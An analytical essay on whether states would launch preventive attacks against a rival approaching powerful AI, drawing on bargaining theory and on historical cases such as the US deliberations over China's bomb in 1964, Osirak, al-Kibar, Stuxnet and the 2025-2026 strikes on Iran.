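Judging how close a rival is to powerful AI would probably be harder than judging how close it is to a nuclear weapon. Satellites can help to estimate a data center's capacity, as Delaney notes, but they can't show which algorithms it is running or what the resulting models can do. The problem will get worse if developers keep their best models for internal use, though well-placed spies would help. It is also clear that a nuclear program has succeeded once the country has a working bomb. Nobody has identified an equivalent point for AI, so a government that planned to wait until the last minute wouldn't know when to attack.

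Patell and Guest argue that uncertainty can also help prevent war. Foreign governments may doubt that AI can deliver a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to threaten their survival. They may also expect to catch up later. Each of these views reduces the reassurance they need to refrain from attacking.

This is compatible with what Debs and Monteiro say about mistaken wars. In the example, the government attacks if it puts the chance of a dangerous program above 56%. Doubt prevents a war if it lowers the estimate of a government that was sure of the danger to 40%, and causes one if it raises the estimate to 60% for a government that would otherwise have known its rival was harmless.

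### How well do the assumptions hold?

*States act as one.* Fearon leaves out leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, although he thinks such motives are very important in practice. Powell models a state with two factions. The faction in power may choose war if winning would improve its chances of staying in office, even when the country as a whole would do better with a deal. Fighting leaves less to divide, but the faction expects a large enough share to end up better off than it would under a deal. In theory, the outside faction could persuade it not to fight by promising to share power later, but that promise is no easier to believe than one between states. The ruling faction is more tempted to fight if it expects to win with few losses and if holding office is very valuable.

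The rising side may be divided too. In the United States private companies build the most advanced AI, so the government would be making promises about work it doesn't directly control. Foreign governments may not distinguish between the companies and the state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

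*The winner takes everything.* In the example, a war settles the dispute permanently, and the winner collects the whole flow of benefits. Few wars are so decisive. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that an explanation of war should also explain peace, and Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) complain that theories of this kind don't. If a power shift makes every bargain impossible, it is hard to see why the two sides would ever stop fighting short of total victory.

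This matters even more for a limited attack, which may only delay the rival. Suppose that a strike lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 and only postpones the shift from 0.6 to 0.3, while the 60–40 split continues. After the shift the declining state will get at most 0.4 a period, so each period of delay gains it 0.2, before discounting. These gains don't outweigh that loss until the delay reaches eight periods. A government that would rationally fight a decisive war might therefore be foolish to launch a strike from which its rival could recover in two or three periods.

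The basic model assumes that keeping the peace costs nothing, since states pay for wars but not for the weapons that deter them. Powell finds that if deterrence is expensive enough, a state may prefer to fight once and save the money afterwards, even if power isn't shifting. President Eisenhower considered something like this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". An AI race that required enormous spending every year, with no end in sight, could create a similar temptation.

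Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states will behave peacefully. Monteiro and Debs object that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they fought the Second World War. Copeland would reply that Japan expected to decline, but the models still explain only one of several paths to war.

*Nobody can limit or share the new power.* This assumption most deserves questioning, because a small change can be enough to make a bargain possible. If the rising state in the example could hold its future chance of winning to 0.65 rather than 0.7, peace would be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 5.5) = 5.05 to its rival, just above the value of war. Fearon, like Fuerst, concludes that a rising state can have good reason to limit its own strength, and adds that it might transfer some of it to others. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory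 were expected to let others make matching gains, and sometimes did. Such a transfer has to be reliable, so the rising state needs a way to make its promise believable.

Sharing power is also risky for the state that gives it up. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more, and the Winter War followed. In later work that Powell describes, Fearon found that states can still avoid war in such cases by adjusting the terms step by step, if each concession changes the military balance only slightly. War is harder to avoid when one concession shifts the balance suddenly, as handing over a mountain pass might, because the state that conceded can no longer resist the next demand.

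## Why did the United States not bomb China's nuclear program in 1964?

The Soviet Union and China, both hostile to the United States, acquired nuclear bombs in the first twenty years of the nuclear age. Both times, some people wanted the United States to attack before its rival could build an arsenal. The target would have been the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1954, and China in the early 1960s. No president ordered either attack. The China case is more useful because declassified papers record the arguments on both sides almost up to the day of the first Chinese test.

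### The lead over the Soviet Union

The United States had the only atomic bombs until August 1949, and many more than the Soviet Union for years after that. The historian Marc Trachtenberg called this lead a "wasting asset", meaning one that loses value over time. *Historical Trends on Preemption* reports that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill both voiced the logic of attacking Stalin while the monopoly lasted. Gentile, writing about American postwar planning, describes the idea of preventive war as widespread, though leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans held a strong ideal of never striking first. But in August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly favored a war for the sake of peace, and the government disowned his speech.

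President Truman had practical as well as moral reasons to decline a preventive war against the Soviet Union. During the years when the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, the United States had too few to be confident of winning. It had 9 warheads in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, and its bombers lacked fighter escorts and detailed information about their targets. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, concluded that even dropping atomic bombs on seventy cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

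After the first Soviet test, American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 200 bombs by 1954 or 1955, perhaps enough to force the United States out of a war. Truman responded by rearming. The new forces took about two years to change the military balance, and by then he was about to leave office.

President Eisenhower, who had worried about the cost of staying ahead indefinitely, kept the question of preventive war open for longer. In 1953 he told his advisers that he would prefer to delete a line in a draft policy ruling out the aggressive use of force against Soviet-controlled territory. But historians broadly agree that he rejected preventive war, in large part because the new weapons were so destructive. By the end of 1954 his government had settled on an essentially defensive strategy.

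*Historical Trends on Preemption* attributes American restraint mainly to moral aversion to starting a war. That aversion probably mattered, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the military problem, since nobody could promise Truman a quick victory. Trachtenberg concluded that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had realized, and admitted that he had been wrong about this too. Reviewers in Jervis, Betts and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (2012) praised his research, but the political scientist Richard Betts thought Trachtenberg was a little too sympathetic to preventive war and didn't stress its drawbacks enough.

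### Kennedy's alarm

Mao Zedong authorized a nuclear weapons program in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. The Soviet Union helped at first, but cooperation began to break down in 1959, and China never received the promised sample bomb. When John F. Kennedy became president in 1961, what the US government believed about the program was mostly conjecture.

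Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used newly declassified documents to reconstruct how Kennedy's government responded to China's nuclear program. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, told John McCone, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and that the United States should be ready to act unless China gave up the program. William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, remembered the president wondering aloud whether an anonymous plane could destroy the Chinese facilities, since there were "only" a couple of them.

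State Department officials expected the damage from a Chinese bomb to be mostly political. They thought a successful test would impress China's neighbors, who might then accommodate Beijing and loosen their ties with Washington. CIA analysts also worried that other countries would want bombs of their own. Officials did not think China would soon be able to defeat the United States, so these worries were closer to Fearon's fear of a rival's future leverage than to Copeland's fear for survival.

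In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent the Defense Department a list of ways to force China into a treaty banning nuclear tests. The list included sabotage, a naval blockade, an invasion by the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, air attacks on the nuclear facilities, and the use of a small nuclear weapon against a single Chinese target. In a covering memo far more cautious than the list, General Curtis LeMay called overt force unrealistic because China might sign a treaty under pressure and then break it. He also warned that acting alone would risk retaliation and a wider war. The chiefs thought China might give in quickly if the Soviet Union cooperated with the United States.

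### The approach to Khrushchev

Relations between China and the Soviet Union were by then openly hostile, so the hope of a joint effort had some basis. Bundy made the first approach over lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963, but Dobrynin changed the subject to an American plan for a nuclear force that would include West Germany. A Pentagon official, Arthur Barber, proposed dropping or changing that plan in return for Soviet help against China, which might begin with political persuasion and end with joint air strikes. Kennedy was willing to consider the trade, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that too many allies were involved.

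An odder idea appears in the diary of Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who noted on 21 June that Foster had spoken of an "accidental drop" on the Chinese facilities. This presumably meant a bombing that the attackers would pass off as a mistake. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) points out that the sites were deep in the country's interior, where a bomber would have had no innocent reason to fly.

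In July Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to finish a treaty limiting nuclear tests. He also cabled Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act to limit or prevent Chinese nuclear development, or accept American action. Harriman got the treaty, but Khrushchev showed no interest in either option. He denied that a nuclear China would threaten him, and said it would become more restrained once it had the bomb, because countries without one shouted the loudest. Although a Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow, Burr and Richelson think Khrushchev could not have survived politically if he had discussed an attack on another communist state.

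Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind. On 31 July, days after Harriman reported his failure, the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional air attack that would damage and delay the Chinese program as much as possible. Bundy later dismissed the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The request shows that he was wrong about the planning, but it doesn't prove that Kennedy had decided on anything, because armed forces write many plans that nobody means to use.

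### Bombers and commandos

The Joint Chiefs finished their plan in December 1963. It required so many bombing sorties that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites instead. Their civilian superiors almost certainly ignored the suggestion.

A covert raid seemed less drastic than bombing. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, visited Washington and asked for American transport and technical help to land commandos at the nuclear sites. He told Kennedy that CIA officials had called the operation feasible. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba two years earlier, which he thought had been based more on hope than on realistic appraisal. The two governments agreed to set up a group to study the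 raids. That autumn a Nationalist pilot tried and failed to fly a U-2 spy plane with an infrared camera over Baotou to learn whether the suspected reactor there was already running, in which case the Americans would not attack it.

### Robert Johnson's analysis

Up to this point nobody on the civilian side had analyzed in detail what a Chinese bomb would change, or what an attack would achieve. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, did both. (He shared a surname with Lyndon Johnson, who became president when an assassin killed Kennedy in November 1963.)

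Robert Johnson's first study, which he finished in shortened form in October 1963, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter the real balance of power in Asia. The United States could strike China without China being able to strike back at American territory. China would therefore risk destruction by using nuclear weapons first, so Johnson thought it would do so only if the mainland came under serious attack. In a passage collected by the National Security Archive, he granted that the bomb had "direct military value" as a deterrent against attack on Chinese territory.

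*How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) includes another passage in which Johnson wrote that even intercontinental missiles would not remove the imbalance. He expected the United States to face much the same problems as before, such as border fighting and revolutionary movements with Chinese support. The political effects worried him more, but he thought Washington could limit them by reassuring its allies. Robert Komer, a White House staff member, told Bundy that if Johnson was right about Chinese caution, there was less reason to attack.

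His second study, in April 1964, examined the attack itself and compared four methods:

- An American air attack would take too many sorties to destroy the targets completely.
- The Nationalists could not carry out an air attack without American help, and the United States could not convincingly hide that help.
- Agents already inside China could not do it because there weren't any.
- A team of about a hundred Nationalist saboteurs could do great damage to one plant. Hitting several plants at nearly the same time would be much harder.

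A successful strike would have benefits, mainly by removing an immediate reason for India and perhaps Japan to build bombs. But the United States might not know about all the sites. Johnson expected even a successful strike to gain only four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defenses. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in the region. He concluded that the threat did not justify the risks, and that force made sense only as part of a response to major Chinese aggression. Rusk sent the president a summary with this conclusion at the end of April.

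Bundy was not convinced, and he and a colleague complained that a related State Department paper played down the political consequences of a Chinese bomb. He had written on another memo about a strike that he was for it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* presents this note as support for bombing, but Burr and Richelson point out that he may only have favored more analysis.

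### The decision and the test

On 15 September 1964, Rusk, Bundy, McCone and the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, met and decided it was better to let China test its bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider attacking the nuclear facilities only if the United States and China were already fighting. Rusk would ask the Soviets once more about joint steps, possibly including a joint attack. The president approved these decisions the same day.

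According to McCone's record of the lunch, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964-1968, Volume XXX, China*, he wanted a spy flight over the test site to learn when the test would come. Rusk replied that the date made no difference to him, because the test was inevitable and he knew of no political action he would take if he knew the date. In Bas and Coe's model, a government waits and attacks when the weapon seems imminent, but the U.S. government could see that the test site was nearly ready and had stopped regarding the date as important.

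Two days later, in a lower-level discussion, Defense Department official Henry Rowen argued for an attack. He accepted that little would change in the short run. But he said Soviet power had grown enormously in the fifteen years since the first Soviet test, and in another fifteen years China could have crude intercontinental missiles. The United States might feel driven to spend $30 billion on missile defense, and India could probably build a bomb within a year. Rowen thought a limited, non-nuclear air attack could destroy the two key installations and delay the program by two to five years.

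Robert Johnson replied that China was far behind where the Soviet Union had been in 1949, and that the United States would find it very hard to repeat the attack two or three times. His superior, Walt Rostow, argued that the Soviets had grown more cautious after getting the bomb. He and Komer also asked whether an American attack might encourage Egypt to destroy Israel's nuclear facilities. Rowen readily admitted that he had combined the best case for an attack with the worst case for what China would do if it were not attacked.

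Dobrynin turned Bundy down again on 25 September. He said that he took a Chinese bomb for granted and that it had no importance for the Soviet Union or the United States. On 15 October, the day before China tested its bomb, the CIA's scientific intelligence office reported that China could test at any time and probably would within six to eight months.

### Why the president refused

The best-supported reason in the papers is fear of a war with China that the United States would have started on its own. The September decision was against an "unprovoked" and "unilateral" attack, so the answer might have been different if China had provoked the United States or another country had joined in. If the president's advisers had thought the bomb harmless, or that bombers couldn't destroy the plants, they would have had no reason to reserve the right to attack during a war or to ask the Soviets for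 help. Burr and Richelson also consider the president's aversion to a confrontation with China the most important factor. He showed it again in 1965, when he escalated the war in Vietnam but avoided steps that might bring China in.

Without a Soviet partner, the United States had more reason to fear Chinese retaliation. As the Joint Chiefs had argued in 1963, Soviet cooperation was valuable largely because it would make China less likely to hit back. Dobrynin's refusal came ten days after the United States decided against acting alone, so it did not cause that decision, but it ruled out joint action.

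Another reason was that China's bomb was expected to have little effect on the balance of power. In Powell's terms, the shift looked small compared with what a war would destroy. This was Robert Johnson's view, and it had become the State Department's basic position. Rusk liked Johnson's analysis, although nobody knows whether the president read it carefully. But in November 1964 McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that a nuclear China was a greater long-term threat than North Vietnam, and that China's nuclear facilities would be worth bombing if the United States began heavy bombing of the North. The State Department's analysis seems to have weakened the case for an attack without persuading everyone who favored one.

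The intelligence was even worse than officials realized. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, and in August 1964 they concluded that a test was unlikely before 1965. Baotou had no plutonium reactor, only a plant that processed uranium. China's first bomb used highly enriched uranium from another plant, at Lanzhou. American analysts had estimated in one assessment that the Lanzhou plant had fewer than half the stages it needed, but it had produced its first suitable uranium by mid-January 1964. Even a perfectly executed raid on Baotou that summer would have left Lanzhou running. With hindsight this is the best argument against an attack, but it can't explain much of the decision, because officials didn't know at the time that Baotou was the wrong target.

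Robert Johnson and Rowen agreed that China could rebuild after an attack. Rowen wanted to attack and Johnson didn't, even though Rowen expected a shorter delay. They disagreed about the value of the delay, which depended on how dangerous China would be afterward.

The election was probably the least important reason. President Johnson was running as the peace candidate against Barry Goldwater, and a war with China would have ruined his campaign. But less than two months before the vote, he let his advisers ask the Soviets about a joint attack, though he may have expected them to refuse. He also did not attack after he won.

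No evidence has appeared that the United States ever carried out a covert operation against the program, but a small doubt remains. Richard Helms of the CIA told the planning group in September that he had raised covert action several times at the White House, where staff had told him to keep his mouth shut. Komer suspected that several people at the meeting concluded that secret planning was under way, and he suggested to Bundy that a rumor of a decision against acting would be the best cover for any such planning.

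### What officials predicted and what happened

| Prediction | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear China would be intolerable | Kennedy | The foreign policy disaster he feared did not occur |
| China would remain militarily cautious | Robert Johnson, CIA analysts | Mostly right |
| The first bomb would use plutonium and would probably come after 1964 | CIA analysts, August 1964 | It used uranium and came in October 1964 |
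| China could have crude intercontinental missiles in fifteen years | Rowen | Nearly right: China first tested one over its full range in 1980 |
| India could probably build a bomb within a year | Rowen | India tested a nuclear device in 1974 |
| China would soon be able to fire missiles from submarines | US naval intelligence, 1965 | China did not test-launch one from a submarine until the early 1980s |

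Rowen was roughly right about the missiles but overestimated how much they would matter. China fought the Soviet Union on their border in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it did not use its bomb as cover for conquering its neighbors. On the day of the test, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Burr and Richelson think the test may have sped up the reconciliation between China and the United States, because President Nixon decided that he needed a new approach to a nuclear China.

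In hindsight, the fears about proliferation seem better founded. Intelligence reports soon indicated that leaders in India and Japan were considering nuclear programs. India eventually built a bomb, though Japan never did. An attack on China might have prevented India's bomb, but only if it had set China's program back permanently rather than for a few years.

These outcomes do not prove that restraint was the safer choice in 1964, since nobody can observe the results of an attack that never happened. Officials had to judge Chinese intentions from very little evidence, and Kennedy could have looked farsighted if the government in Beijing had been more reckless.

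### The Soviet threats of 1969

In 1969 it was the Soviets who raised the idea of an attack with the United States. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border that March, and in August Moscow threatened action against China's nuclear forces. That month a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would respond to an attack on Chinese nuclear facilities.

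The Nixon administration did not publicly encourage the idea. In September Elliot Richardson, the State Department's second-ranking official, said that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel grew into a massive breach of the peace. There is some disagreement about what Nixon thought in private. Burr and Richelson note that the writer Patrick Tyler believes he seriously considered tacitly supporting a Soviet attack. They also leave open whether Moscow ever meant to attack. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport on 11 September and border talks began in October, so the threats may have been meant to get China to negotiate.

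By then, China had tested a hydrogen bomb, in 1967, and an attacker could no longer rule out nuclear retaliation. China also had a long land border with the Soviet Union, so Moscow had more to fear from a war than Washington had in 1964. Both governments considered an attack when they felt threatened, but neither would help the other.

### How far the precedent reaches

The American decision not to attack in 1964 is hard to reconcile with the idea that a weak target invites a preventive attack. China had no nuclear weapons and could not strike American cities, and the United States had studied its nuclear sites for years. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson both seriously considered an attack, but Johnson refused to start a war over China's nuclear program.

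But the officials who argued for restraint expected a Chinese bomb to change little. We can't tell from this case what they would have done if they had expected the weapon to overturn the balance of power, or if Khrushchev had said yes. A government that expected a rival's AI to give it a decisive strategic advantage would have to reject Robert Johnson's main premise before it even considered the downsides of an attack. We also can't tell what bombing would have achieved, and evidence on that has to come from countries whose nuclear facilities were attacked.

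## What did attacks on nuclear programs achieve?

Robert Johnson expected that bombing China's nuclear plants would delay its nuclear program by four or five years. Nobody tested his estimate, but Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks by states on nuclear facilities outside China since 1941. Most were part of a larger war, but the few in peacetime are closer to what a government might do to a rival's AI program.

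The delay from an attack is the difference between when the target could build a bomb after the attack and when it could have built one without the attack. Nobody can observe when it would have succeeded without the attack, so people who agree on what an attack destroyed can still disagree about what it achieved.

### Osirak, 1981

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor that the French called Osirak. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets its members have civilian reactors inspected by the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iraq had wanted a different type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France had not supplied it. That September Saddam Hussein, then vice president, called the purchase the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

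Israel therefore had good evidence of what Saddam wanted, but it was much less clear how much plutonium the reactor could make. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) collects estimates of its annual output: 8 kilograms according to Israel, 4 according to France, 2 according to the Iraqis themselves and about 1 according to the CIA. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms. Iraq could have made that much in under eight months by Israel's estimate, or in about five years by the CIA's.

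The CIA thought Iraq could raise the reactor's plutonium output to 10 kilograms by surrounding the core with uranium, but doubted that it could do this without the French or the inspectors noticing. French technicians worked at the site all the time. Reiter reports that making enough plutonium for one weapon would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used extra fuel, which only France supplied.

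Israel first tried sabotage, and in the spring of 1979 its agents damaged the core of Iraq's reactor while it was waiting in a French port. Iranian jets raided the reactor site in September 1980, early in the Iran–Iraq War. According to Fields in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, the CIA reported that they had hit only secondary buildings. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started running. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

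The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid twelve days later, in Resolution 487, as a clear violation of the UN Charter. It called the attack a serious threat to the whole inspection system, recognized Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear program and said Iraq was entitled to redress. It also called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection. But the Council imposed no sanctions, so Israel faced few consequences beyond the condemnation.

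### Did the raid stop Iraq's bomb?

Israel claimed that the raid had set Iraq back by at least a decade. Bill Clinton later called it "a really good thing" because it kept Saddam from developing nuclear power. Yadlin, who flew on the mission, wrote in 2025 that it had "eliminated Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions", a claim that the Libertarian Institute quotes and disputes. The best evidence for these views is that Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991.

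Iraqi scientists have since described how the country's nuclear program continued after the attack on Osirak. Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from prison and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors would keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants, and to build walls that would blow outward in a bombing and leave the structure standing.

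The new program used enriched uranium instead of plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the form needed for a bomb, but centrifuges can raise that share by spinning uranium gas at high speed. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000, which Jafar expected to be ready by 1993 or 1994. The Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991, and UN inspectors then found and dismantled the program. As a result, the forces that invaded in 2003 found no active program.

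Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), used new Iraqi sources to argue that the raid on the Osirak reactor had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route, but it also triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq wanted to learn skills at Osirak that it could later use in a better reactor, away from inspectors, and never meant to make its bomb material at Osirak itself.

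In the best defense of the raid, Jeremy Tamsett argues that destroying the Osirak reactor pushed Iraq into uranium enrichment, where it met supply and engineering problems that it could not overcome by 1991. Reiter replies that Tamsett's estimate of Osirak's output, 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, is far higher than even Israel's, and that the inspectors and the French would have stopped Iraq from making that plutonium. Iraqi scientists also had not finished designing a weapon by 1991, a problem they would have faced with either plutonium or uranium.

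It is less certain how far the raid created Iraq's ambition to build a bomb. The former Iraqi scientist Khidhir Hamza wrote that Saddam ordered his scientists to build one in December 1979, well before the attack. If so, the raid enlarged an existing ambition. But Hamza is a poor witness. Saddam's son-in-law called him a professional liar, and a former weapons inspector who had written an article with him concluded that he exaggerated. Scientists who say their work was harmless until Israel bombed it may not be reliable either, since they have their own reasons to say so.

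Iraq spent far more on a bomb after Israel's 1981 raid on its reactor than before, so the raid did not end its nuclear ambitions. It is harder to say whether Iraq would have got a bomb sooner without the raid. Saddam was at war with Iran and might have started a secret program anyway. The war over Kuwait stopped him, but he brought that war on himself, and Israel could not have counted on it in 1981. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* explains that Scott Silverstone uses the case to illustrate what he calls the preventive war paradox, in which a military success leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

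### Al-Kibar, 2007

By 2007 Israel knew that Syria was secretly building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the air force could destroy it easily, but he refused because an attack on a sovereign country without warning or public justification "would create severe blowback". Israeli aircraft destroyed the unfinished reactor that September.

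Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. It did not retaliate, and no evidence has appeared that it tried to build another reactor. Few governments condemned Israel, so some observers thought many were privately pleased. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid for more than ten years, which let Syria's leaders ignore it without openly backing down.

The bombing of Syria's reactor was the clearest success among the peacetime attacks. Syria had only one reactor and depended on foreigners to build it. It had also hidden the project from the IAEA, so it could hardly ask other countries for help replacing it. Because civil war began in 2011, we can't know how long the effect of the bombing alone would have lasted.

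### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by changing their speed while the operators' instruments showed nothing unusual. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it.

The Stuxnet worm destroyed perhaps a thousand of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium and soon had more centrifuges than before. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. The worm killed nobody and did not start a war, and for some time the Iranians did not know why their centrifuges were failing. Once they knew, they could defend against the same method. Sabotage of this kind is cheaper than bombing, but it left the plant, the scientists and the uranium in place.

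### Iran, June 2025

By 2025 Iran had several important nuclear sites, some underground, and could make its own centrifuges. Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (2024) warned that Iranian scientists could rebuild fairly quickly after an attack. The IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, so the locations of the declared ones were known. The agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far from the 90% needed for a bomb.

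Israel began bombing that day. Iran reportedly told the IAEA that the first strikes had missed its sites at Fordow, Isfahan and Bushehr. The Arms Control Association's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* (2025) called it unlikely that the United States would supply the weapons needed to reach deeply buried plants, but American aircraft dropped them little more than a week later. By the time the fighting stopped after twelve days, Israel and the United States had destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants.

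Official accounts of the result differed widely. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the program. In an early assessment, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a delay of less than six months, according to QOSHE's *Military force may have delayed Iran’s nuclear ambitions*. In July a Pentagon spokesman estimated a delay of one to two years. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025), early intelligence indicated a delay of several months or, at best, a few years.

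Assessments differ partly because some are based on damage to buildings, while others estimate the time Iran would need to make a bomb, which depends on what survived. A country with 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% and a small hidden centrifuge hall could be close to a weapon even if every large plant were destroyed.

One facility shows how little outsiders could confirm about the effects of the bombing. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began before they could. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in a network of tunnels that the attackers targeted, but that nobody outside Iran has confirmed its location or condition.

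### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, about eight months after the first campaign. Their targets included military forces, Iran's leaders and nuclear sites that had survived or been only partly damaged in 2025, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026). The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *After the strike* (O'Hanlon and Talmadge, 2026) noted that Trump also hoped to overthrow the government. These broader aims make the war a poor test of what a limited attack on a weapons program can do, though it shows that a limited attack can lead to a wider war.

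The attack interrupted talks between the United States and Iran. According to The Conversation's *Neither preemptive nor legal*, negotiators had finished their most intense round two days earlier and had agreed to continue. The heaviest fighting died down in April, but no talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work have followed.

In April Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that most of Iran's highly enriched uranium was probably still at Isfahan, which the airstrikes had damaged less than other sites, according to Israel National News' *IAEA chief* (2026). But on 18 November he told reporters that the agency could not say where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* reported. Both statements may be right, since the first was about what was likely and the second was about what inspectors could confirm.

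The agency reported on 13 November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. Besides the 440.9 kilograms, it had lost track of 8,599.6 kilograms of uranium at lower levels of enrichment, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly warns against inferring too much from this. Both figures predate the attacks, and a failure to verify is not evidence that Iran has moved anything toward a bomb.

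Other evidence suggests that the attacks did lasting damage. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the facilities bombed in either year (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*). More than a year after the first strikes, the quick recovery that Chatham House feared had not begun at any known site. But Iran was unlikely to rebuild at sites that the United States and Israel had bombed and were still watching, so if it has started again, it has probably done so elsewhere.

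Trump suggested on 12 November that the United States didn't need a deal with Iran to end the war. At the time, the State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that the government wasn't certain it had destroyed the program. Richard Nephew, a former American official who worked on Iran policy, argued earlier in the year, in an article carried by QOSHE, that Iran still had the material for several weapons and that airstrikes alone probably could not stop it from building them.

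The attacks have therefore delayed Iran's nuclear program, but for an unknown length of time. Iran is not known to have built a bomb, and it has lost its large enrichment plants. But it has kept inspectors out of every site except the Bushehr power plant, so a secret program would be much harder to detect now than in 2025.

### The wider record

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines when states attack nuclear facilities, using every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear infrastructure of a country without nuclear weapons. Counting plans as well as attacks gave the study more cases and included governments that came close to attacking but stopped.

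Governments have considered many attacks on nuclear programs. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked for American help against a South African plant, as Kennedy had earlier asked for Soviet help against China.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a country was more likely to attack another's nuclear program, or seriously consider it, if the two had a history of violent conflict, if the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests were opposed. A separate team reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same result for violent conflict. This confirms that the calculation was done correctly but doesn't test the finding on new cases.

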